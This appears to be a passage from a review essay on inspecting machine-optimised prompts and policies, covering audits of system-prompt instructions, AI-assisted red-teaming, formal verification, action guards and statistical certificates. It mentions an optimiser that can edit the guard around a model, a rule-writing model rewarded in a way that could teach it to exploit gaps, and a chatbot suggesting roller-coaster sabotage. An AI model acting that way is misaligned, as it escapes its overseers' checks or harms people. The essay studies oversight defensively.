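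1. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed passages and labels. Its instructions were to include doubtful cases, because people would remove the mistakes later.
2. Six trained annotators accepted, rejected or corrected the proposals, and could add passages that the model had missed.
3. Three experts reviewed what was left. A passage kept the label "problematic" only if all three agreed.

The final set has 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones. (The abstract gives a total of 3,249 instructions, which doesn't match.) Of the 88 products, 34 had at least one problematic instruction, usually alongside protective ones. The experts set aside another 29 borderline passages, such as "Never end or suggest ending the conversation." They could not settle whether these were bad instructions or legitimate design choices, so a measured error rate would depend partly on who decides what counts as bad.

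Before the audit, all six annotators labelled the same 20 passages, and their agreement was 0.933. This is weak evidence of how well they recognise bad instructions. If the sample had the same mix as the final set, it would have contained 0.6 problematic labels on average (20 × 74/2,420). If 0.933 is a simple share of matching answers, annotators who labelled every passage protective could have scored at least as high. High agreement also doesn't show that the labels were accurate, because six people with similar training can all miss the same fault.

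The audit can't provide a miss rate either, because nobody knows how many bad instructions the prompts contained. Requiring unanimity probably increased the number of misses. If each expert recognised a bad instruction 80% of the time and they judged independently, all three would recognise it only 51% of the time. In fact they discussed the cases together, so the real figure could be quite different. Lin and colleagues chose the rule because a false accusation could damage a product's reputation. For someone who approves a prompt before release, a miss is worse than a false alarm, because it puts a bad instruction into use rather than leading to an extra test. She should therefore probably investigate a passage if even one reader objects to it.

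The method also excludes most of what an optimiser writes. Lin and colleagues judge only additional clauses and rules about conduct, and leave out "core logic", meaning instructions that the product needs in order to work. Optimised prompts consist largely of rules about how to do the task. An audit like this would probably leave out SkillOpt's rule against spreadsheet formulas, though it's the kind of instruction a user might object to. Each label also belongs to one passage, so auditors have no natural way to record two rules that are harmful only together. The prompts had grown to an average of more than 30,000 characters by the end of 2025, so the two rules may be pages apart.

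### Testing whether instructions are followed

An inspector could let a program search the model's behaviour for trouble and read only what the program flags. Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025), in *Offscript*, built such a program for the standing instructions that users give to chatbots. They used 65 sets of instructions that people had posted on Reddit, each about how the chatbot should find or present information. The auditor, GPT-5 Mini, held conversations with GPT-5 Chat, tried to make it break the instructions, and flagged any conversation in which it appeared to have broken them.

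The auditor flagged at least one conversation for 84.6% of the sets of instructions. Two experts then reviewed the flagged conversations. Both confirmed a violation in 22.2% of them, and at least one did in 48.1%, so neither expert saw a violation in more than half. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.38. (The paper gives their simple agreement as 61%, but its other figures imply about 74%.)

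Some false alarms came from unreasonable tests. One user had asked for Australian spelling, and the auditor told the chatbot to copy out American spellings exactly, which it did. Other cases were hard to judge because a standing instruction conflicted with a new request. A user wanted concise answers, for example, and the auditor asked for three paragraphs. The instructions had no rule for which should take priority, and an inspector could have spotted that gap by reading them.

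Nobody reviewed the conversations that the program did not flag, so its miss rate is unknown. The program also looks for instructions that the model fails to follow, but the most harmful instruction in a prompt may be one that the model follows perfectly. Still, Clark and colleagues noticed that complicated instructions, such as rules for switching between short and long answers, often failed. An inspector could look for such passages while reading a prompt and test them first.

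### A reason, a source and an exception for each rule

Two systems from 2026 that write instructions also keep structured records, which could help a reader find out why a rule exists.

*Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue* (Li and Wu, 2026) describes a system that repairs the memory and instructions of fictional characters in long conversations. The system also revises its own rules for diagnosing and repairing problems. Each revision comes with the exact change, links to the earlier repairs that support it, its intended effect, and the version to restore if it fails. The model that proposes the change must also give a counterexample, a case where the new rule should not apply.

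In one illustration, a character keeps becoming intimate before the other person has shown any interest. The system has learned that broad changes to the character's permanent instructions weaken its voice, while changes to the guidance for a particular scene work better. It therefore narrows its rule to call for changing the scene guidance when this problem occurs, provided the character's basic instructions are sound. Someone who saw only the new rule might wonder why it has that condition, but the linked repairs would explain it.

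Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *NLPG*, keep a different kind of record for agents with several components. When a run fails, a critic model works backwards through the components and writes a correction for each one it holds responsible. The program groups identical corrections for the same component and type of failure, and counts how many separate runs support each. The priority of a correction is approximately

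(supporting runs / evaluated runs for that component) × critic's confidence

If 6 of 40 runs support a correction and the critic's confidence is 0.8, the priority is 6/40 × 0.8 = 0.12. A reader with the run identifiers could open the six runs and check whether the correction fits them, but she can't check the 0.8 this way because it's the critic model's own estimate. The program uses a new set of corrections only if the set also passes a comparison on held-out examples.

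Records like these might have exposed the false claim in Melcer and colleagues' study that the logic puzzles always have definite answers. A link to the source puzzle would have let a reader check whether every character's honesty could be determined. A request for a counterexample might have turned up a puzzle with no definite answer, which would have refuted the claim. A stated reason alone would probably not have helped, because the critic model had explained its view and was still wrong.

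Neither group reports testing whether the records help people. Li and Wu report that bad replies fell from 14.00% to 4.94% in their company's internal evaluation and that people preferred the new dialogues in blind comparisons, but those people judged only the dialogues, not the records. Liu and colleagues call their corrections interpretable because of how the system builds them. *Promptimizer* comes closest to a test with readers. It showed participants the patterns of failure behind proposed edits, and they found its edits easier to understand. But its prompts were also better organised and participants had helped to steer them, so the study can't isolate the effect of the explanations. Records for single rules would also do little to help people find harmful combinations of rules unless they included the other rules in use at the time.

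### Letting a model point out suspicious passages

A language model could read the whole prompt and flag passages for the inspector, as Claude did in the first round of Lin and colleagues' audit, but she might accept its judgement instead of forming her own. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) studied this risk with 71 students who looked for failures in a shopping chatbot. Each student worked alone for 12 minutes and with three AI assistants for 12 minutes. One assistant suggested ways to provoke a failure, another (the Detector) flagged possible failures in the chatbot's replies, and the third drafted the report.

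| | Working alone | With AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to provoke a failure | 248 | 310 |
| Attempts that the student judged successful | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Attempts rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The assistants may have helped students find more failures, or persuaded them to call more replies failures. No independent expert judged the replies, so it is unclear which happened. Some students credited the Detector with catching safety problems they would have missed, and others complained that it flagged harmless replies.

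The Detector flagged 275 of the 310 assisted attempts. Students recorded the same category of failure as the Detector in 96% of these cases, and submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. Park and colleagues warn that such assistance could replace the judgement it should support. But the students judged only 51 attempts successful, so at least 224 of the 275 flags did not lead to that verdict. The students seem to have kept the Detector's labels and wording while often rejecting its conclusion, which would mislead anyone who read the reports later.

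These students examined a chatbot's replies, which at least show what the chatbot did. An inspector of instructions and her assistant must both predict what the model will do, so she might rely on the assistant even more. Park and colleagues' results suggest having her list suspicious passages herself before she sees the assistant's list, though they did not test this.

### Who checks the assistant

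Park and colleagues also interviewed four professional evaluators of AI systems, who wanted to know when someone had last updated the assistants, how reliable the Detector was, and whether the suggested attacks were becoming repetitive. Some worried that a model used to audit another model would share its blind spots. The same worry applies if one model writes the instructions and a closely related model reviews them, since a false belief that led the first to write a bad rule could also lead the second to judge it correct.

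Park and colleagues recommend recording the version of every auditing assistant and evaluating it regularly. Otherwise, a fall in reported failures might mean that the product has improved or only that the Detector has changed. A person who reviews every flag can catch the assistant's false alarms, but she won't discover what it missed unless she also examines a sample of the passages it didn't flag.

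Researchers could test this more directly by planting faults in optimised prompts. They would insert instructions that they have already shown to cause bad behaviour, then give the prompts to readers who don't know which ones contain them. The faults should include openly bad rules, pairs of rules that are harmful together, and rules that only a specialist or someone with the transcripts could recognise. The researchers would count misses and false alarms for people alone, the assistant alone and both together, with and without records of where each rule came from. This would supply the missing error rates, and researchers could repeat the test on a new version of the assistant.

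Such a study would have to be fairly large. If readers missed 30 of 100 planted faults, the 95% margin of error would be about nine percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an assistant reduces the miss rate from 30% to 20%, researchers would need roughly 290 planted faults in each condition, and more if each reader judged several. The results would still cover only the kinds of fault the researchers thought to plant, and an optimiser model with knowledge they lack may introduce other kinds.

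## Policies written as programs or logical rules

If the optimiser writes a program instead of a prompt, an inspector can rely on the system to follow it as written. She may still overlook a fault, but she can use another program to search for faults.

Such a search can sometimes end in a proof, which covers every input of a stated kind and not just those somebody tested. For example, if SkillOpt's spreadsheet rule were a function, an inspector might be able to prove that no saved workbook has a formula in the target range.

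### Searching for a counterexample

Suppose a shop wants a program that calculates refunds, and the first draft has four lines:

```
fee = 0 if damaged else 5
refund = price - fee
if days > 30: refund = 0
return refund
```

Customers who return an undamaged item pay a fee of 5, and nobody gets a refund after 30 days. The shop requires that the refund is never negative and never more than the price, for any whole-number price from 0 upwards. Counterexample-guided synthesis alternates between proposing a program and looking for an input on which it fails:

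1. The proposer suggests the draft above.
2. The checker looks for a combination of price, days and damage that breaks the requirement. It finds an undamaged item with a price of 3, returned after 10 days, for which the refund is −2.
3. The checker adds this input to a list that every later draft must handle correctly. The proposer now waives the fee for prices below 4.
4. The checker finds a price of 4, for which the refund is −1, and adds that to the list.
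5. The proposer changes the fee to 5 or the price, whichever is smaller. The checker establishes that no input breaks the requirement, and the loop stops.

The checker is often an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. It treats the price as an unknown, rather than trying prices one by one, and works out whether "the refund is below 0 or above the price" has a solution. If there is none, the requirement holds for every price. Here a person can check the result by hand. The fee always lies between 0 and the price, so the price minus the fee does too, and the only change the third line can make is to set the refund to 0.

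In step 5 the proposer could also have waived the fee for all prices below 5. A customer who paid 4 would then get 4 back, while a customer who paid 5 would get nothing. The solver would still accept this program because it meets the requirement, which doesn't cover fairness between customers.

Older systems used a search procedure to propose candidates. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) used language models instead. The models had to work out a regular expression, a compact description of a set of strings, from examples of strings inside and outside the set. After each guess, a checker returned counterexamples, which are strings that the guess classified wrongly. In the hardest group of simple expressions, GPT-oss-120B succeeded in 3.2% of runs with random examples only, 23.8% with counterexamples, and 38.1% when it also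 had to reflect on its mistakes and repair its drafts. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached 85.7% with the full method.

The repairs were necessary because the models sometimes proposed expressions that contradicted examples already in the prompt. Including a counterexample in the prompt therefore doesn't ensure that the next draft handles it, so the loop has to check every draft against the whole list. The researchers also had GEPA write strategic advice for the model. The advice helped somewhat with easier expressions, but the benefit was less clear with harder ones, which they suggest may be a sign of mild overfitting.

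The checker in these experiments had the exact answer, but a developer who needs a new policy does not. She has to write down requirements, as the shop did, and the loop will find only violations of those requirements.

### Copying a neural network into a decision tree

Neural networks can learn to control a game or a machine by trial and error, but their behaviour is hard to verify. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore trained a network first and then copied its behaviour into a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the current state, such as whether the ball is more than three units to the left of the paddle. Each answer leads to another question or to an action. Their algorithm, VIPER, works in rounds:

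1. The current policy plays several games. In the first round the network plays, and after that the latest tree plays.
2. For every state that came up, the program records the action that the network would have chosen.
3. The program adds these records to the earlier ones and draws a training sample from all of them, favouring critical states.
4. It trains a new tree on the sample.

After the last round, the program returns the tree that did best in validation. The trees have to play because their mistakes lead to states the network would never reach, and a tree trained only on the network's own games would not learn how to recover from them.

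To find the critical states, VIPER uses the network's estimates of future reward. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward to expect if the player takes action a in state s and follows the network from then on, and V(s) for the total if the player follows the network straight away. The weight of a state is

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where the minimum is over all available actions. It measures how much the worst action would cost. In cart-pole, a standard test problem, a cart has to move so that the pole on top of it stays upright, and a perfect run earns 200 points. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the pole is upright and still, and the expected reward is 200 after the best push and 199 after the worst. This state has a weight of 1. If the pole is tipping over and the figures are 190 and 10, the weight is 180. The tree then trains on the second state 180 times as often, provided both are equally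 common in the records.

Without the weights, the tree would learn to match the network's actions in as many states as possible, which can be a poor goal. Bastani and colleagues construct a problem in which a policy that differs from the best one in a single state gets no reward, while a policy that differs almost everywhere gets nearly the maximum. The weights also made the trees smaller. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and actions) for a perfect score, while an earlier method that treated all disagreements as equally bad needed 7,967.

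The researchers then used solvers to prove properties of the trees.

| Task | Nodes | What they proved | Limits of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | Small changes to the state do not change the action | Five states only |
| Toy Pong, with a wall as the opponent | 31 | The paddle never misses the ball (after a repair) | The ball starts in the upper half and has a minimum vertical speed |
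| Cart-pole, moving to the right | 3 | The pole stays up | First 10 steps only, with simplified physics |
| Cart-pole, balancing in place | 3 | The pole settles upright | Starts very close to upright, with approximate physics |

Each of these proofs took less than five seconds of computing. For Atari Pong, the same check on a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the five states and did not finish within an hour for the fifth. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the Atari tree wins, because they had no mathematical description of how the game's state changes.

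For toy Pong, there is a proof that a decision tree policy keeps the game going forever. It only has to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again from that point. The tree divides the possible states into regions, and within each region the ball and paddle move according to linear equations. The claim can therefore be written as a large set of linear inequalities, which the solver Z3 can check.

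The 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. After examining this case, the researchers found two ways to fix it. They could add a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action, or make the paddle one unit longer. Z3 proved that with either repair, the player never loses. The original network did not make this mistake, so the error came from copying the network into a tree.

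A solver can verify a tree that is too big for a person to understand. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 endpoints if every question has two answers. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER because people cannot work through a deep tree's calculations themselves. Harder tasks need bigger trees. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored about 4% lower than the network.

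A policy can be verified even if it contains no readable rules. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small neural networks directly. A model checker then used a complete description of the environment to calculate the exact probability that each network meets a requirement. All 18 policies, across three environments, reached the best possible probability. An inspector would have a proof about each policy, but the policy itself would be a list of numbers.

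### Short programs for a racing car

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) describes a method meant to produce policies that people can read and verify. A person first writes a sketch, a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed standard feedback controllers and conditions for switching between them. These controllers compare a sensor reading with a target and respond to the current error, the recent total error and how fast the reading is changing.

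Searching for the program with the highest reward worked badly. Verma and colleagues note that reward can vary irregularly from one program to the next, much as scores do when an optimiser edits a prompt. On the easier of two tracks, the resulting program took more than two minutes a lap. On the harder one, the search reached its 12-hour limit without finding a program that could finish a lap. The researchers therefore trained a neural network first, as in VIPER, and searched for programs that imitate it. They used reward only to choose the starting program and to decide when to stop.

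The resulting program for acceleration fits on three long lines and uses two of the 29 sensors. It sets the target engine speed to 0.44 on the simulator's scale if the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and to 0.40 otherwise. An engineer can see at once what this does, but not why the targets are 0.44 and 0.40 or why one coefficient is 48.79, because the numbers came from an automatic search.

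Verma and colleagues say interpretability is qualitative and hard to demonstrate through experiments. But they designed their search to favour interpretable programs. It allowed at most five nested conditions, and if two programs had lap times within a second of each other, it chose the one with fewer conditions.

They also proved that the acceleration command always stays between −54.53 and 53.03, though they admit this is not very useful because the simulator cuts off extreme commands anyway. Their second proof is more informative. It shows that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last few readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next.

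The programs were 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one, but they could finish laps on four new tracks where the network crashed. Researchers often cited results like this as evidence that programs generalise better. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues suspected that the programs finished simply because they drove more slowly (*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, 2025). They retrained neural networks with a reward that gave half as much credit for speed.

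| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76% finished) |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69% finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (all finished) |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (all finished) |

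The percentages cover only the networks that learned their training track, which were 13 of 30 for G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 for Aalborg. The cautious reward therefore made training unreliable, but most of the networks that learned could also drive on new tracks. This weakens the argument that a policy handles new inputs better just because it is a program. It does not affect the argument that programs are easier to verify, since Verma and colleagues could not verify their network in a reasonable time.

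### When a language model writes the program

A language model can write ordinary Python, so nobody has to design a special language or a sketch. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write and revise programs that land a spacecraft or drive a car. The model received each program's score and pictures of what the program had done. They report results comparable to those of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The model also wrote a short description of the idea behind each program. These descriptions may help a reader, but only the code controls the spacecraft or car, so a wrong description would not lower the program's score.

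In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) used generated code to restrict or replace a model. Their starting point was that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition came from illegal moves. They had the same model write two Python functions for each of 145 text games, one to propose moves and one to check whether a move is legal. A separate program ran the code in the game, collected up to five failures with their error messages, and had the model revise the code. It kept a tree of versions and chose which to revise next partly by how often each made legal moves. This resembles the loop for the refund program, except that the counterexamples come from playing the game and nobody proves that none remain.

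Lou and colleagues used the code as a verifier and as a policy. The verifier checks each move that Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses and makes the model try again if the move seems illegal. The policy chooses the moves itself, so no language model is needed during the game. The table shows the results for 16 one-player games, with rewards from 0 to 1.

| Player | Average reward | Games without illegal moves |
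|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 | 6 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 | 8 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with code as verifier | 0.745 | 9 of 16 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort | 0.844 | 14 of 16 |
| Code alone | 0.870 | 16 of 16 |

According to the paper's abstract, the verifier prevented all illegal moves in the 145 games, but that result came from separate tests, with ten runs of up to 1,000 moves per game. In actual play, some illegal moves got through in seven of the 16 games. In a sliding-tile puzzle, 3.4% of moves were illegal, compared with 15.3% without the code. One possible reason is that the code proposed the moves in the tests, while in play the verifier judged moves proposed by a language model, which may make different mistakes. A proof that the verifier accepts only legal moves would have covered both the tests and actual play.

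The code alone had the highest average, but it beat GPT-5.2 in only three games, lost in five and tied in eight. GPT-5.2 played each game just five times because of the cost, so the difference in averages is weak evidence that the code plays better. But the code costs almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640.

In the printed part of the Minesweeper code, an inspector would have to read more than 200 lines, including comments, to check the function that chooses a move. The function first looks for squares that must be safe. For example, if a square shows 2 and the program has already identified two mines next to it, the other neighbours are safe. If it finds no safe square, it estimates the risk of each remaining one. One line sets the total number of mines to 10, with a comment that this is common for an eight-by-eight board. A reader can spot and question this assumption.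 On a board with 20 mines, the program would still make legal moves, but some of its risk estimates would be wrong.

Other systems check generated programs less thoroughly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) has a language model write Python policies for games with several agents. It validates each policy with a syntax check and a short trial run, which catch programs that crash but not bad strategies.

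### Safe controllers that stall

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) combined generated programs with proofs on a simulated industrial task. A steel mill passes a hot slab between rollers several times until it is thin enough. Before each pass, the controller decides how much to reduce the thickness, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote controllers in Python and revised them using detailed results from a simulator. The best controller from 52 searches scored 55.5 on the eight scenarios used for feedback, against 41.0 for a simple hand-written one. On a wider set of 81 scenarios, the scores were 60.9 and 46.7.

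The researchers audited 174 controllers with a program that combines static analysis (examining code without running it), proofs by Z3 and automatically generated tests. The program took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller and proved the key safety properties for all 174.

Yet the best controller stalled under some operating conditions outside the range used in the search, a problem that neither the score nor the proved properties had revealed. A controller can keep every command within safe limits without finishing the slab, just as a refund program that always returns 0 would meet the shop's requirement. Siboni and colleagues conclude that the specification must also require progress.

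The same controller also exceeded the limits on rolling force or torque 13 times across the 81 scenarios, compared with 4 times for the hand-written controller. The proofs did not cover this problem because the audit checked properties of the controller's commands, and force and torque depend on how the steel responds to those commands. Proving that the controller respects the limits would require a mathematical description of the steel, and the proof would be only as reliable as that description.

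The researchers found a practical remedy for the stalling. Simulating the programs takes little compute, so an operator can simulate a small group of different controllers on each new job and use the one that does best. This worked even under conditions where the best single controller stalled. However, it relies on the simulator, and an inspector would have to read several programs instead of one.

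### Turning written rules into logic

Most rules that organisations want an AI system to follow exist only in prose. A solver can't use them until someone translates them into formulas or code, and language models now do much of this translation.

*interwhen* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns each rule in a written policy into a checking function and produces a map of when to call each function. For example, when an agent tries to cancel an order, the system calls a function that takes the order number, payment source and refund destination. The researchers want the translation to be sound, so that each function gives the same verdict as its rule on every input, and complete, so that every rule has a function. To check the code, a language model writes a formal specification of the rules in Lean, then an implementation with a proof that it matches the specification.

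That proof connects two things that a language model wrote. It can't establish that the specification matches the original prose, because the prose has no formal meaning to compare it with. Suppose the shop's policy is "Customers can return items within 30 days", and the model translates it as

today − order date ≤ 30

A customer orders a coat on 1 March, receives it on 25 March and asks to return it on 5 April, 35 days after the order but only 11 days after delivery. The program refuses the refund because it counts 30 days from the order, but the shop may have meant 30 days from delivery. The proof that the program implements the formula is correct in both cases. The earlier proof about the four-line program would not reveal such an error either, because the refund stays between 0 and the price whichever date the program counts from.

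A solver can help to expose the ambiguity if somebody suspects it. Given one formula with the order date and another with the delivery date, it can search for a case in which they disagree, such as the coat. The shop's manager doesn't need to understand logic to decide whether that customer should get a refund. But the solver can compare only the formulas it receives, so it can't find this case if nobody thinks of the delivery date.

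*Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (2025) uses a similar method for robots. A language model turns an instruction into a task specification, then uses the specification to write the robot's program. A solver checks the program against the specification. If the model misunderstood the instruction, the specification and the program will probably share the mistake, and the check will pass.

Two other systems check the translation more carefully. *VeriGuard* (2025) clears up ambiguities in the user's request, then tests the generated code and proves that it meets stated conditions. *AutoCedar* (2026) translates an organisation's requirements into Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, and checks the result against a reviewed target for each requirement. *RAISE* (2026) explains that the target includes permissions the rules must grant as well as upper limits on access. The required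 permissions matter because a policy that denies every request would satisfy any upper limit. AutoCedar also keeps a record that links each source sentence to the checks and rules derived from it, so an inspector can trace a questionable rule back to its source, which a finished prompt rarely allows.

*RAISE* also uses the solver's findings to train the language model that writes the rules. When a draft grants access that it shouldn't, the solver can sometimes return a request that shows the violation, and the training rewards drafts that satisfy the required properties. This training could teach the model to exploit gaps in the properties, as with any flawed reward, so the people who review the properties have more responsibility than before.

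### Checking actions before they happen

A developer can also keep the language model in charge and put a program between the model and the outside world. This program, a guard, inspects each action that the model proposes and blocks it if it breaks a rule. The model may ignore its prompt entirely, as long as the guard works. With the shop's refund rule, the developer could therefore obtain three different assurances:

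| | What it covers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proving the refund program | The refund stays between 0 and the price for every input | The shop forgot a requirement, such as fairness between customers |
| Proving a translation of the return rule | The code matches the formula for 30 days | The formula counts from the wrong date |
| Enforcing the return rule on a chatbot | The guard blocks any refund that its check rejects | The check is wrong, receives a wrong date or doesn't run |

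Many rules depend on what happened earlier, so the guard has to keep a record. For example, a rule might let an agent send emails, but not to outside addresses after it has opened a confidential file. *Tether* (2026) presents such a guard and a way to verify its policy. The user specifies the policy, a starting state and the bad states that the system must never reach. A language model then tries either to prove in Lean that no sequence of actions, however long, leads to a bad state, or to find a sequence that does.

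The language model's reliability matters less here than in translation because Lean checks every step of the proof. A model that reasons badly will fail to produce a proof instead of producing a false one. If the search runs out of budget before finding a proof or a counterexample, the user won't know whether the policy is safe. Someone who knows what to worry about still has to describe the bad states. If the description covers emails but not uploads, the proof will be valid, but the agent will still be able to upload the file.

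A guard also has to run at every point where the rule applies. In the system that *interwhen* describes, this depends on the map from actions to checking functions, which a language model also writes. If the shop's chatbot can issue vouchers as well as refunds, but the map covers only refunds, the chatbot can issue a voucher for an amount that the guard would block as a refund.

Guards can't enforce every kind of rule. A program can compare a date with a limit, but there is no obvious formula for challenging people gently, an instruction that Nepal and colleagues' chatbot hardly ever followed. A developer could use a second language model as the judge, but then the guard's behaviour would again depend on a model's weights. Blocking a bad action is also easier than ensuring a good one. To stop the chatbot from refusing a valid refund, a guard must be able to recognise a valid request itself,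 which is much of the chatbot's job.

Optimisers have begun to rewrite the code around a model as well as its prompt. In *Self-Harness* (2026), an agent examines records of its own failures, proposes small changes to its harness (the software that connects it to its tools and surroundings) and keeps a change only if it passes regression tests, which check that things that worked before still work. Pass rates rose for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, including on tasks held out from the search. But regression tests cover only the cases in the test set, and a proof about a guard applies only to the version it was written for. If the guard is part of the harness, the developer has to stop the optimiser from editing it or repeat the proof after every edit.

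## What a certificate could cover, and for how long

A proof about a guard applies only to the version it was written for. A test of a prompt has the same limit, and it also covers only a sample of inputs. The seventh premise of the argument for auditability is that a passed check gives us information about new inputs. A check can do this only if the inspector specifies which inputs she means and what has to stay the same.

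A certificate is a claim about behaviour together with the conditions under which it holds. Suppose a shop's chatbot may promise refunds only within 30 days of delivery. A certificate for that rule, with invented details, might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Text | The prompt file of 12 March, identified by a checksum |
| Model | One exact version |
| Settings | No randomness, at most 1,024 tokens per reply, rules in the system prompt |
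| Inputs | Refund requests from British customers, drawn at random from March |
| Violation | A promised refund more than 30 days after delivery, according to a named checking program |
| Rate | Below 0.6% |
| Confidence | 95% |

If any of these is missing, nobody can work out whether the certificate still applies after an update.

### How many tests a claim needs

If the true violation rate is p, the chance that n independent tests contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, the inspector looks for the rate at which such a result would occur only 5% of the time:

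p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. With 500 clean tests, the bound is 0.6%. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests. On 100,000 refund requests a month, the first bound still allows up to 600 wrong promises and the second up to 100.

If the inspector finds violations, she can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which gives the same answer as before when there are no violations and a higher one otherwise. One violation in 500 requests raises the bound from 0.6% to about 0.9%, and two raise it to about 1.3%. To establish a rate below 0.1% while allowing for one violation, she needs about 4,700 requests. She has to fix the number of requests in advance, because stopping as soon as the figure looks good would make the bound too low.

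Requiring zero violations also rejects many good prompts. A prompt with a true violation rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, would pass 3,000 tests without a violation only 22% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, a prompt would need a rate of about one in 28,000.

The tests must be cases where the rule applies. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, a paper on models that decide whether to block or allow a request. They define the missed-attack rate as a share of attacks, not of all requests. If one request in 100 is an attack, a random sample of 500 requests contains about five attacks. If a guardrail blocks all five, the 95% confidence upper limit on its missed-attack rate is still 45%.

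Ten messages from each of 50 conversations are not 500 independent tests, since a chatbot that misunderstands a customer once may repeat the mistake in all ten messages. The checker's mistakes matter too. If it recognises only 80% of violations, a clean result on 500 requests puts an upper bound of about 0.75% on the true violation rate.

### Why the search's own examples do not count

An optimiser chooses the prompt that did best on its examples, so a clean record on those examples is weak evidence. Suppose it tries 20 prompts on 300 examples, and each prompt breaks a rule 1% of the time. Each prompt then has a 5% chance of a clean record. If the results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 has a clean record. The inspector would then receive a prompt with 300 clean tests and wrongly certify a rate below 1%.

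The problem is worse for training examples because the optimiser model reads them and can write their answers into the prompt. Fresh examples avoid both problems, provided nobody uses the results to choose another prompt.

A developer can choose one prompt first and then test only that one. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes this procedure for a system that checks mathematical answers with formal proofs. The researchers choose a setting on development data, then run a single Clopper–Pearson check on separate data, without correcting for the settings they rejected. Their guarantee covers the complete frozen pipeline, from generating answers to selecting one. The chosen setting passed in 12 of 20 ways of splitting the data, so the outcome can depend on the split. A developer who tries a new split after each failure is running several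 checks, so the guarantee for a single check no longer applies.

### Certifying several prompts at once

The other option is to test several prompts on the same fresh examples and apply a stricter standard to each. With 20 prompts and a total failure probability of 5%, the Bonferroni correction gives each prompt a failure probability of 0.25%. A prompt with no violations in 500 examples then gets an upper bound of 1.2% on its violation rate, instead of 0.6%. The bounds hold for all 20 prompts together, so the developer can pick any prompt that passes.

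*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applies this principle to choosing prompts. The developer supplies candidate prompts, a loss function that scores each reply, a risk limit α and a failure probability δ. The method calculates an upper bound on each prompt's risk and returns the prompts whose bound is below α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of every returned prompt is within α. The risk can be the average loss, the loss among the worst replies, or a measure of how unevenly losses fall across users.

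Zollo and colleagues tried the method on 20 system prompts for a chatbot, using 3,500 requests. They wanted 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies would have a toxicity score of 0.05 or lower. On held-out requests, the prompt with the best average helpfulness score exceeded the limit, while the prompt the method selected stayed within it.

The two prompts are very similar. Both tell the model that it is a helpful chatbot. The first gives it a mission "to provide accurate information, share wisdom, and be friendly", and the second tells it to focus on "spreading positivity, sharing knowledge, and being kind". When a user asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the model suggested a way under the first prompt and refused under the second. That is a single exchange, but the toxicity results also differed. Someone who inspected only the two texts would have had little reason to expect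 a difference.

This certificate sets no limit on the most toxic 7.5% of replies. It also covers only a toxicity score assigned by another model, which may differ from what users find toxic. The method can also return no prompts, in which case the developer has to improve the system or accept a higher limit.

These guarantees hold even when scores rise and fall irregularly. Some older methods adjust a single threshold and assume that the risk changes in one direction as the threshold moves. Zollo and colleagues' method tests each prompt separately, so it does not need that assumption. According to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), the guarantee from testing a series of thresholds in a fixed order also holds if the risk goes up and down along the series.

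Jawad and colleagues added an optimiser. They want a guardrail prompt that lets through as many harmless requests as possible while missing at most a share α of attacks. Their simpler method, CPS, works like this:

1. GEPA runs on several random resamples of the training data and writes one prompt for each.
2. The program tests all the prompts on separate examples and calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound for each, with the Bonferroni correction.
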